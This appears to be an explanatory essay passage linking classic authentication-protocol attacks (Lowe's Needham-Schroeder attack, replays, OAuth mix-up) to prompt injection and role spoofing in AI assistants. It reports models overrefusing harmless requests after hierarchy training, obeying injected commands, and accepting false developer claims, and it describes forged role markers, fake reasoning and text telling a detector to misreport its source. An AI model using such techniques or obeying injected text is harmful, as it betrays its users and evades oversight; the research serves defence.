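Now let $A$ be Ana's assistant and $B$ her bank. The assistant opens a session with the travel company's agent, $I$, which has a key pair like any other user of the network but is dishonest. $I$ takes part in two runs of the protocol at once, as itself with $A$ and as $A$ with $B$. Writing $I(A)$ for $I$ posing as $A$, the messages go in this order:

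- Run 1, $A \to I$: $\{N_a, A\}_{K_i}$
- Run 2, $I(A) \to B$: $\{N_a, A\}_{K_b}$
- Run 2, $B \to I(A)$: $\{N_a, N_b\}_{K_a}$
- Run 1, $I \to A$: $\{N_a, N_b\}_{K_a}$
- Run 1, $A \to I$: $\{N_b\}_{K_i}$
- Run 2, $I(A) \to B$: $\{N_b\}_{K_b}$

$I$ can't read the bank's reply, which is encrypted for $A$. But the reply has exactly the form that $A$ expects from $I$, so $I$ forwards it to $A$. $A$ decrypts it and sends the bank's nonce back to $I$, encrypted with $I$'s key.

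At the end, $A$ correctly believes that it has a session with $I$, but $B$ believes that it has a session with $A$, which never contacted it. Only $A$ could decrypt message 2, and it did so as part of its session with $I$. $I$ also knows both nonces, which Burrows and colleagues had suggested $A$ and $B could include in later messages to prove who sent them. In Lowe's example, $B$ is a bank, and $I$ sends it both nonces with an order to transfer £1000 from $A$'s account to $I$'s.

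Lowe's repair adds $B$'s name to message 2, which becomes $\{B, N_a, N_b\}_{K_a}$. If $I$ forwards this message to $A$, $A$ finds $B$'s name where it expected $I$'s and stops the exchange.

### Why the belief logic passed it

Burrows and colleagues had analysed this protocol in 1989. They noticed the problem with old public keys but found nothing wrong with the other three messages. One of their starting assumptions was that $B$ believes $N_b$ is a secret between $A$ and $B$. This belief is false in the attack because $A$ hands the number to $I$, even though $B$ made it up and encrypted it for $A$ alone. Cervesato, Meadows and Pavlovic, in *An Encapsulated Authentication Logic for Reasoning About Key Distribution Protocols*, trace the failure to this kind of step, where the logic needed conclusions about secrecy that it could not verify.

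Restating the messages also hid the gap. In the restated message 2, $B$ tells $A$ that $N_b$ is a secret shared by $A$ and $B$, but the real message contains two numbers and no names. The analysts had in effect added the name that Lowe's repair adds, so they analysed something close to the repaired protocol.

Researchers disagree about whether Lowe found a flaw at all. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed". The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who controls the network but is not one of its users, and it offered authentication to principals that choose to communicate securely. Under those assumptions, $A$ would never have opened a session with $I$. Syverson and Cervesato discuss Dieter Gollmann's argument that the attack reveals no flaw if $B$ only wants to know that $A$ is communicating, but does reveal one if $B$ wants a secure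 channel to $A$. They add that nobody had ever deployed the protocol.

Needham's defence seems right as a reading of his paper, but it gives Ana little reassurance, because her assistant's job includes opening sessions with strangers' services.

### Four levels of authentication

Gollmann's distinction implies that a designer must state what a protocol is supposed to establish before anyone can call it broken. *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) defines a series of possible goals. Each requires something to be true of $B$ whenever $A$ finishes a run (a single execution of the protocol) apparently with $B$. The same test applies with $A$ and $B$ exchanged.

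| Level | What is true of $B$ | Protocol that reaches this level but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | $B$ has been running the protocol | Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, from the responder's side |
| Weak agreement | $B$ has been running it, apparently with $A$ | Andrew secure RPC handshake |
| Non-injective agreement | $B$ also played the expected role, and the two agree on specified data, such as a key | Wide-mouthed frog |
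| Injective agreement | As above, and each of $A$'s runs corresponds to a separate run of $B$'s | A protocol whose messages an intruder can merely reorder |

Aliveness holds in Lowe's attack, because $A$ was present and decrypted the nonce, but weak agreement fails because $A$ was running the protocol with $I$.

In the Andrew handshake, a client and a server already share a key. They exchange nonces, and then the server sends a new session key. That last message contains nothing the client knows to be new, so an intruder can replace it with the last message of an earlier run. The client and server were still talking to each other, but the client ends up with an old session key and the server with a different one.

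In Burrows's wide-mouthed frog protocol, $A$ sends a session key to a server with a timestamp. The server checks the timestamp, replaces it with a current one and forwards the key to $B$. An intruder can keep a message valid indefinitely by repeatedly sending the server's output back to it for a new timestamp. $B$ can then accept the message again as the start of another session. The names and the key match, but $B$ counts two runs of the protocol when $A$ started only one. An agent that made the same error could pay Ana's plumber twice on a single order.

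The last row of the table is Bill Roscoe's still stricter requirement that every message, up to the last one the party sent, must have occurred as the protocol specifies. A protocol can satisfy injective agreement but break this requirement if an intruder delays one of two messages from a server so that they arrive in the opposite order. Syverson and Cervesato doubt that any practical attack breaks Roscoe's requirement without also breaking injective agreement.

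A protocol can fail to guarantee even aliveness. Burrows and colleagues proposed a simplified version of the Yahalom protocol and described it as stronger than the original. In *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (1994), Syverson showed that an intruder could send $A$'s own nonce back to $A$ as if $B$ had chosen it, and use $A$'s answer to obtain a valid reply from the server. $A$ then believes it has exchanged a key with $B$, who took no part. The intruder doesn't learn the key, so the immediate damage is small.

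Syverson also gave a more damaging attack on the same protocol, in which the intruder gets the key. It requires $B$ to accept two joined nonces in place of one. Paulson objects to published attacks of this type because nonces have a fixed length and software would detect the wrong length. Syverson had stated the assumption that $B$ would accept them, and the attack that sends $A$'s nonce back doesn't depend on it.

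### A classification of replays

Syverson counts any later use of a captured message, or part of one, as a replay. His taxonomy sorts replays by where the message came from and where it ends up.

Replays can be classified by the message's origin and destination. The message can come from outside the current run or from inside it. An attack that uses a message from outside is an *interleaving* if it requires the two runs to overlap in time. Otherwise it is a *classic replay*, such as Denning and Sacco's use of an old certificate. An intruder can send the message back to its author (a *reflection*), divert it to a third party, or let it reach the intended recipient late (a *straight replay*). Any origin can combine with any destination. In Lowe's attack, $B$'s reply reaches $A$, for whom $B$ encrypted it, but in the wrong run, so this step is both an interleaving and a straight replay.

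The classification is useful mainly for judging defences:

| Defence | Works against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a message is fresh | Classic replays | Interleavings and replays within a run |
| Tying a message to its run | Classic replays and interleavings | Replays within a run |
| Encrypting the sender's name with the message | Reflections | Diversion to a third party, and straight replays |
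| Making sender and recipient both unmistakable | Reflections and diversion to a third party | Straight replays |

Syverson concluded that BAN logic addresses only classic replays, because its freshness test gives no grounds for rejecting a message sent a moment ago in a different run. Every nonce in Lowe's attack is new, so the test gives no grounds for rejecting those messages either.

Lowe's repair stops a straight replay by adding the sender's name, so it looks like an exception to the table. The name works here because the two runs have different partners, so $B$'s name also shows which run the reply belongs to. It would not have distinguished two runs that were both between $A$ and $B$.

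### Nonces, timestamps and counters

Paulson illustrates the first two with car keys. The earliest electronic key fobs sent a fixed code, which a thief could record and play back. A fob could instead encrypt the current time with a key it shares with the car, but then it needs an accurate clock. Or the car can send the fob an encrypted random number and unlock when the fob returns the number. This needs no clock but takes three messages instead of one.

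*Formal Methods for the Analysis of Authentication Protocols* reports Needham and Schroeder's conclusion that the party who needs proof of timeliness should generate the nonce. Einar Snekkenes gave an example of what can happen otherwise. A central computer queries a set of sensors, and each sensor signs its answer together with a nonce it chose. An intruder can hold up a query, send it to the sensor several times and pass on whichever answer they prefer, and that answer will still be genuine and recent. To prevent this, the computer must issue the nonce and the sensor must answer each nonce only once.

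Snekkenes found that BAN logic yields the same result for both versions of the sensor protocol. He then proved more generally that if there is a proof in BAN logic that a protocol meets a goal, there is also one for any protocol with the same messages in a different order, even an insecure one.

A nonce also can't protect the first message of an exchange, because the recipient hasn't had a chance to issue one. An order that arrives unprompted needs a timestamp or a counter instead.

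Timestamps work in a single message, but their security depends on the clocks. In guidelines quoted by Syverson and Cervesato, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham say that clocks must differ by much less than the maximum acceptable age of a message, and that everyone must trust whatever sets them. An attacker can still replay a message within that age unless the recipient keeps a record of the messages it has accepted. Kerberos allows a few minutes and calls for this record to be checked, but Burrows and colleagues found that some implementations omitted the check.

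With a counter, the recipient remembers the last number and refuses any message whose number isn't higher. Neither side needs a clock, but both must keep track of the count, and an intruder can predict the next number. If the counter serves as a challenge, an intruder can send a future number early, collect the answer and replay it when the count reaches that number. Abadi and Needham therefore accept counters only if the protocol protects the number so that an intruder can't imitate the challenge.

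### Naming the principals

None of these values would have stopped Lowe's attack. The year before, Abadi and Needham had published the rule that a message should name anyone whose identity affects its meaning, and Lowe cites his repair as an instance of it. The rule follows from a broader one, that a reader should be able to interpret a message from its content alone. Ana's "yes, go ahead" in the group chat breaks both rules because it doesn't name the payee or state the question it answers.

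It matters which names a message contains. Syverson and Cervesato construct a protocol in which every message contains its sender, recipient, protocol, version, place in the sequence and a timestamp, and they claim it is immune to replay. But the message that gives $B$ a session key doesn't identify who else has the key, so $B$ doesn't know whom the key is for, even though the message is authenticated.

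The broader rule also has exceptions. In Encrypted Key Exchange, a protocol that starts from only a password, the early messages must look like random data. If they had recognisable content, an eavesdropper could try likely passwords until one produced something readable.

### The same omission in OAuth

OAuth, the protocol behind many "connect your account" buttons, could let Ana's assistant read her calendar without learning her password. The assistant's software, called the client, sends her browser to the calendar provider's authorization server. Ana logs in there and approves the access, and the server sends her browser back to the client with a short code. The client exchanges the code for a token that lets it read the calendar.

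OAuth 2.0, as published in 2012, didn't require the response that carried the code to identify the server that issued it. A client that uses several authorization servers therefore has to rely on its own record of where it sent the user. In 2016, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz analysed OAuth in a formal model of the web and found the *mix-up attack*. In this attack, one of the client's authorization servers is dishonest and tricks the client into believing that it is dealing with that server while Ana logs in at an honest one. The client then sends the honest server's code to the dishonest one, which may be able to use it to reach Ana's account.

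RFC 9207, a 2022 specification by Karsten Meyer zu Selhausen and Daniel Fett, adds the issuer's identifier to the response. The client compares it with the identifier of the server it meant to use and rejects the response if they differ. Without this identifier, the client is in the same position as $A$ in Lowe's attack. Each begins a run with a dishonest partner and receives a genuine reply from somebody else, and the reply contains no name to compare.

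Only clients with more than one authorization server are exposed to the attack, and an assistant that connects to whatever services its user asks for may have dozens.

### Checking protocols by machine

After publishing his attack, Lowe showed that a program could find it. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* models $A$, $B$ and an intruder as interacting processes and checks them with FDR, a program that searches the sequences of events such a system can produce. The intruder could intercept any message, open those encrypted with its own key, replay those it couldn't read, and build new ones from nonces it had learned. FDR confirmed that $A$ could rely on having reached $B$, but it also found a sequence of eight events after which $B$ commits to a session with $A$ that $A$ never sought. It found no attack on the repaired protocol. Such tests typically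 took less than two minutes.

Lowe had used FDR to examine a system with one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce. He proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one.

Newer tools can handle an unlimited number of runs directly. The 2017 tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* explains how one of them, ProVerif, represents the protocol and the adversary as rules of the form "if the adversary knows these things, it can obtain that one", and combines the rules to work out what follows from them. With this approach, the program may never finish. Tamarin, another widely used tool, describes a protocol as rules for changing the state of a system, and an analyst can guide the proof by hand when the automatic search gets stuck. Both tools can test for properties like Lowe's agreement levels.

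ProVerif and Tamarin improve on a belief logic mainly in how they treat secrets. Burrows and colleagues had to assume that $N_b$ stayed secret between $A$ and $B$. The two tools work out what an intruder, even one who is a registered user, could learn, and they can usually show the messages that lead to any attack they find. Cervesato and colleagues use a logic for authentication alone but list each secrecy claim to be proved separately. An earlier version of their logic exposed a flaw that careful reviews and another formal analysis had missed in a protocol for distributing keys to groups.

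All of these proofs are about a model of the protocol. Lowe assumed that the intruder can't guess keys, that secret keys stay secret and that nobody can cut an encrypted message into usable pieces. He noted that cipher block chaining, a common method of encryption, can break the last assumption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) closed part of the gap between the model and real cryptography by proving that Lowe's repaired protocol is secure against active attacks when standard, provably secure cryptography replaces the idealised kind.

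A model of a protocol can also omit the detail that makes the real protocol insecure. Paulson once verified a model of a protocol that could authenticate any number of parties in one run. Because of American export controls, the real design avoided encryption and combined keys with random-looking values by a simple bitwise operation. Paulson couldn't reason about that operation, so his model used ordinary encryption. The real protocol turned out to be "absolutely broken" because any dishonest participant could obtain every session key from the run.

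The models also assume that honest parties follow the protocol exactly. In Lowe's repaired version, $A$ always stops when the name in message 2 is wrong. Correctly programmed conventional software does that reliably. A language model that makes the comparison itself might accept an explanation for the mismatch, perhaps one in the same message, and the proof wouldn't cover that case.

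## Telling speakers apart inside the model's input

After the app checks Ana's login and her mail program fetches the email signed "Ana", her message and the email go into the same model. The model can tell them apart only by the marks the application puts around them and by what the texts themselves look like. Several studies from 2026 measured which of these two cues models rely on.

### From a conversation to tokens

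A program called a tokenizer cuts text into *tokens*, which are mostly words and parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers it learned in training, and starts its computation from these vectors.

Before this step, software arranges the conversation according to a *chat template*, a set of formatting rules. For each message, it writes a start marker, the name of the role, the content and an end marker. The role is "user" for Ana's instruction and "tool" for the email. The software joins all the messages into one long sequence.

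The start and end markers are *reserved tokens*, vocabulary entries that only the template may insert. If the email's author types the characters of a start marker, the tokenizer should encode them as several ordinary tokens. The two versions look identical in a log, but the model receives different numbers. Because nobody outside the application can produce a reserved token, it works roughly like the secret key in BAN logic's message-meaning rule, though it identifies only a role.

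With markers that nobody can forge, attribution is easy: look back to the last start marker and read the role name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, proved that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, needs only two layers to do this. In their construction, the first layer records whether the token just before position $j$ is a real start marker ($s_j^{\text{real}}$) or an imitation made of ordinary text ($s_j^{\text{fake}}$). The second layer reads the role at the position with the highest score:

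$$\kappa j + \beta\,\bigl(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}}\bigr)$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is the word "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0$, a role name directly after a real marker gets $2\beta$ from the bracket, and every other token gets at most $\beta$. $\beta$ is large enough that $\kappa j$, which favours later positions, decides only between role names that follow real markers. The model therefore always finds the true role. With $\eta = 1$, it treats an imitation marker the same as a real one.

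Ordinary training can't distinguish between these settings. If no conversation in the training data contains an imitation, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is always 0 and $\eta$ drops out of the formula. A model could also identify speakers by how their text sounds instead of by the markers, and it would do nearly as well as long as users in the training data sound like users.

Some serving software also converts ordinary text into reserved tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, does this to marker text inside tool results. The tokenizers distributed by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have an option that prevents this, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Among the site's 400 most-downloaded chat models, Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations.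 In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option misses the tokens that mark tool calls or tool results, which an agent that reads strangers' mail depends on.

### Training a model to rank its sources

A model also has to learn how much authority each role gives a text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were vulnerable to this attack because they gave a developer's rules and a stranger's web page the same priority. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output.

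For instructions that suited the developer's purpose, the training examples spread the parts of a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, over different levels. The model had to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. When an instruction didn't suit the developer's purpose, the model had to answer as if it hadn't seen the instruction. Every instruction in a web page or tool result counted as unsuitable. The training improved defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data didn't include any. However, it made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

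A later OpenAI paper, *IH-Challenge* by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), states the ranking mathematically. Let $R$ be the set of responses still allowed, which at the start includes every possible response. Going down from the system message, take the set $C$ of responses that satisfy the instructions at each level, and update $R$:

$$R \;\leftarrow\; \begin{cases} R \cap C & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ R & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

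In the second case, the model ignores the lower-ranked instruction, as it does under OpenAI's Model Spec. This settles conflicts, but it doesn't cover the email signed "Ana". If Ana asks for a summary of her mail and the email asks for €2,000, one response can do both, so the formula alone would allow the payment. A separate rule in the Model Spec protects against this: tool output has no authority to begin with.

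Models apply the ranking unevenly even when nobody is attacking them. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models contradictory instructions on minor matters, such as the capitalisation of a field name. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied how it arrived. Among replies that obeyed one of the two instructions, 72% to 95% obeyed the earlier one when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. When the user and a tool result conflicted, Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode off followed the user only about 53% of the time.

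The system role had surprisingly little effect. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's policy at the start, either in the real system role (the developer role for OpenAI's gpt-oss models) or in a user message with a line of text naming the operator. Every model they tested, in every thinking mode, followed the policy more often when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned that their instructions conflicted.

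### What role probes measure

If the assistant obeys the email, it may have mistaken the email for Ana's words, or it may have attributed the email correctly and obeyed anyway. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) therefore examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each token, using a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a token from its activations.

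Real conversations make poor training data for such a probe. User text in them carries the user label and also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn either. Ye and colleagues instead took passages from the web and wrapped each one in five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only what the label does to the activations. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, it then gives

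$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

and a similar score for each other role.

They tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with all the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside a user label. They then tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on 200 real conversations, moving user-style text under a tool label, as happens when someone hides a request in a web page. The text still scored between 76% and 88% as user text (its "Userness"), and never above 20% as tool output.

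To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outsider. They put the same command in 212 framings, some of which simply attributed it to the user, and measured the Userness of the command alone. Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Userness also predicted whether the agent obeyed among the framings that attributed the command to the user, so the probe was measuring more than the presence of that attribution.

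A framing could still make a command more persuasive for reasons unrelated to roles, and the correlation can't rule this out. A second experiment gives better evidence that style itself contributes to an attack's success. Ye and colleagues inserted fabricated reasoning that imitated the model's own, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded the same argument in a different style, the success rate fell to 10%.

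Ye and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a failure to perceive roles rather than a failure to obey the ranking. That may be too broad, because some models may have the relevant information and not act on it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of the conflicts, yet a model that follows the user can still contain a readable signal about how to resolve the conflict.

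### Content cues and structure cues

Cues other than style also mislead models. Edelman and colleagues distinguish *content cues*, meaning what a message says and how it sounds, from *structure cues*, meaning the tokens around it. They call an attack *role spoofing* if an outsider's text uses either or both types of cue to imitate the user. Of all these cues, only the reserved tokens are reliable.

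Their "who said what" test examines the cues separately. They give the model a conversation, pick a snippet that occurs in it only once, and ask whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. They take the model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". In the content version, they merge several real messages into one, so that a user's words appear inside a tool result with no false markers around them. In the structure version, they fill every message with random web text, which gives no hint of its sender, and add false markers.

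Imitation markers fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content than on imitation markers. The results change with the wording of the question, so they don't rank the models reliably. But few of the answers fit a model that identifies speakers only by the reserved tokens.

To see how training could produce this, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations in which each role draws its words from its own distribution. Most of the early training text had no role markers, and a tenth had markers made of ordinary tokens. The model then trained on conversations with reserved markers, after which it judged roles by content. The last stage put user-like words in tool messages and tool-like words in user messages, and rewarded the model for going by the true role. The model learned to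 resist misleading content, but imitation markers, which had not worked before, began to work. In the formula above, the last stage taught the model to rely on structure but did nothing to drive $\eta$ to 0.

The same thing happened in Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open-weight model from Alibaba. Before fine-tuning, it got every "who said what" case wrong when the case contained misleading content or imitation markers. After fine-tuning against misleading content, it got 100% right on new examples of that type, 36% on most imitation markers and 0% on imitations of Qwen's own format. After fine-tuning against imitation markers instead, it got 100% on new imitations and still 0% on misleading content.

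### Injected requests against genuine ones

Mistaking who sent a snippet is harmless unless the agent acts on it. Edelman and colleagues tested this in AgentDojo, an environment where an agent does office work with mail, calendars and files, and some tool results contain an attacker's requests. They first had the real user make each request, then put the same request in a tool result that combined user-like content with imitation markers.

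| Model | Ratio of injected to genuine | Followed when a tool result asked | Followed when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 104% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

GPT-5.4 followed 47.8% of the requests injected through tool results and 49.8% of the same requests when they came from the real user. It therefore followed the injected requests about 96% as often as the user's. Many of the requests are suspicious in themselves, such as forwarding a security code and then deleting the message it came in, and most of the refusals had to do with what the request was rather than who made it.

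The comparison can change how the models rank. Claude Opus 5 followed fewer injected requests than Claude Sonnet 5, but it followed as many from the tool result as from the user, while Sonnet 5 followed somewhat fewer from the tool result. The ratio above 100% is within the margin of error. The ratio is the better measure of whether a model can tell speakers apart. Ana would also care about the raw rate, because an impostor can't get a payment that her assistant refuses to everyone.

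Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler test in which the attacker's injected tasks and the user's tasks come from the same pool, so a request's content is little help in telling who made it. Every model they tried carried out the injected task more than 95% of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time.

These figures assume that the attacker can put any characters into a tool result and that the software doesn't remove or rewrite them, though it does prevent the attacker from inserting real reserved tokens. This permissive setup makes the attack easier, but the vulnerability doesn't depend on it. AgentDojo's default format for tool results alters some characters, which breaks up imitation markers. With that format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at 87% of the rate for genuine requests, but not on Opus 5. With a different common format, and with line breaks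 and quotation marks rewritten, the attack worked at about 83% of the rate for genuine requests on GPT-5.4 and 84% on Opus 5.

Edelman and colleagues found that imitation markers are enough for an attack to work, but they cite evidence to the contrary. Zhan and colleagues gave four families of open-weight models the same attack text and changed only whether the forged markers were encoded as real reserved tokens or as ordinary ones. They also checked that the extra tokens produced by ordinary encoding had no effect of their own. With ordinary tokens, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of the families. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from about 98% to 40%. This suggests that most of the attack's power comes from the reserved tokens themselves, which attackers shouldn't be able to use.

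The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhan and colleagues measured how much the success of one fixed attack depends on real reserved tokens, and even without them it succeeded 11% to 49% of the time in those three families. Edelman and colleagues were looking for an imitation that works, and they tested newer and mostly larger models. The fourth family, represented by Qwen3-8B, also fits their result, since the same change of encoding lowered the attack's success rate by only 8 points. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed that model's reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points, which suggests that the model had been inferring from the text that a new turn had begun. If so, models that reason more may be easier to mislead with imitations, though nobody has shown this across model families.

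### What the remedies cost

*Adversarial training* exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. In IH-Challenge, an attacker model writes a message meant to make the model in training break a higher-ranked instruction, tries it, and revises it several times within a fixed budget. A short program then checks whether the response followed the higher-ranked instruction. After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the instruction hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid people for successful attacks and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks before the training and 11.7% after it.

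The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in chat comparisons fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and its score for how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its science and mathematics results hardly changed. Guo and colleagues found that the gains carried over to types of attack absent from the training data, including fake system messages, which is more encouraging than the Qwen3.5-27B result. One likely reason is that their attacking model kept varying its attacks, while the Qwen fine-tuning used three or four fixed formats. But when they trained an attacker specifically against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

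*Role embeddings* instead encode the role in the vector for each token. *ASIDE* (2025) gives each token a different vector depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data, so the role no longer depends on a marker that may be thousands of tokens back. If someone types an imitation marker into an email, the email's tokens are still marked as data. The developer has to train the model to use these vectors, and the application has to label every token correctly as instruction or data. Edelman and colleagues note that related designs have improved resistance to prompt injection, but that their creators did not test them on forged markers.

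*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that no model can prevent prompt injection perfectly without some enforced separation of this type. One reason it gives is that a model cannot reliably recover where text came from if instructions and data share one representation. The two-layer construction seems to show that it can, provided the markers really are reserved. But the construction does not answer another part of the argument, which is that untrusted text still feeds into the same computation that chooses the next action. An email can therefore influence a model's actions even when the model correctly identifies it as an email.

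A *mismatch detector* checks for role confusion without changing the model. The software that runs the model always has a record of each message's true role, and a probe estimates which role the model is assigning to each token. If part of a tool result registers as something other than tool output, the software can raise an alarm. Edelman and colleagues tried simply asking the model who sent the text, which worked until the injected text included an instruction to misreport its source. The detection rate then fell from 100% to 0% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and to 25% for Qwen3.5-27B.

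Ye and colleagues' original probes are only moderately good detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to user messages and reported scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Edelman and colleagues did much better by training probes on whole artificial conversations of random tokens, where only the markers distinguish the roles. Their probes caught more than 99% of the injections that had worked on the model at least once, with no false alarms on about 2,100 clean samples. A busy assistant may read that many tool results in a week or two, so a false-alarm rate too low to show up in that test could still matter. The probe adds very little computation, but it needs the model's activations, which developers using a model through an API don't get. Anthropic already uses related probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

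This type of probe misses attacks that don't imitate anyone. For example, if a supplier's email openly asks for payment to a new account and persuades the assistant to make it, the probe would classify the email as ordinary tool output.

### Tracking sources outside the model

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids relying on the model's sense of who is speaking. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay whatever the plumber's latest invoice says:

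1. A *privileged* model sees Ana's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, pay that amount to the plumber's saved account.
2. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where every value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

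If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward Ana's mail, the mail isn't forwarded, because the program has no step for that. The invoice can still affect the values in the plan, so if it lists €4,000 instead of €400, the program pays €4,000 unless a policy stops it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested this method with several agents working together. On their extension of AgentDojo, the average rate of successful attacks across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial tasks without attacks, the share completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model plans without seeing any data, so it can't adjust when a tool returns something unexpected. The method also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports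 that, for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, it uses 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

Without any defence, GPT-5.5 fell for none of the 949 attacks and Fable 5 for 1.5% of them, so for these models CaMeL can add little protection on this benchmark to make up for the lost tasks. Two older models account for most of the average. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity, and GPT-5.4's results under role spoofing show how much the choice of attack matters. In exchange for the lost tasks, CaMeL gives protection that doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the attack.

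The guarantee no longer holds when one agent hands work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for a list of job applicants, had the list summarised, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL. An injected instruction in the database had no effect on the first two agents, which treated it as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator's request as its user's instruction, so it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

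They prove that the problem is general. If a system has at least two agents and a source of untrusted data, and an agent can use one tool's result in its request to another agent, then some user instruction will let that data shape another agent's plan. Their repair gives each request a separate channel for data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't see, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. With the repair, successful attacks fell to zero. Task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

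Systems that attach security labels to data and track them through every step face a similar trade-off, because it is hard to tell which inputs a model's output depended on. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that assigning sensitive tool calls to particular agents can reduce the loss of useful work. For Ana, this might mean having one agent read her mail and a different one make payments.

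CaMeL assumes that whatever arrives as the user's request is trustworthy. If Ben's "go ahead and pay me" reaches the assistant from the group chat as user text, the privileged model will write a program that pays Ben, and the interpreter will run it.

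## Handling identity and permission claims made in conversation

Suppose someone new joins Ana's group chat and writes that she is Ana, using a borrowed phone. The application correctly labels the message as user text, but the assistant has no evidence that the writer is Ana. The same problem arises when Ben writes that Ana has already approved his €60. The newcomer is claiming an identity and Ben is claiming permission, and the model receives both claims as ordinary sentences.

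Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, a claim about identity or permission carries no more authority than the message that contains it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) advises people who build agents to have the model say it can't verify such a claim when it has no trusted evidence of the user's identity. It also advises them to have tools that can do serious damage check permission themselves, using login information that neither the user nor the model can edit. The tool check matters because a model can give the right answer and then abandon it a few messages later.

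### A test that the model writes and grades

Abbas and Xu told five models that the user had helped to develop them. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 replied that they couldn't confirm this from a conversation, and Llama 3.2 didn't accept the claim either. The researchers then asked the models to write ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user.

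Claude declined because it would have had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote some questions but described them as a test of knowledge, and still concluded that it could not verify the user. Qwen and Mistral asked about topics such as training data, infrastructure and internal tools, read the answers, and declared the user verified. Qwen also welcomed the user back. Llama decided that it was talking to its original developer, then claimed that it could see its own settings and the servers it ran on. Several of the details it gave did not match the Windows computer that was running it.

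Abbas and Xu, not the developers, prepared the answers outside the model under test, using published information about each model family and detailed explanations of the engineering.

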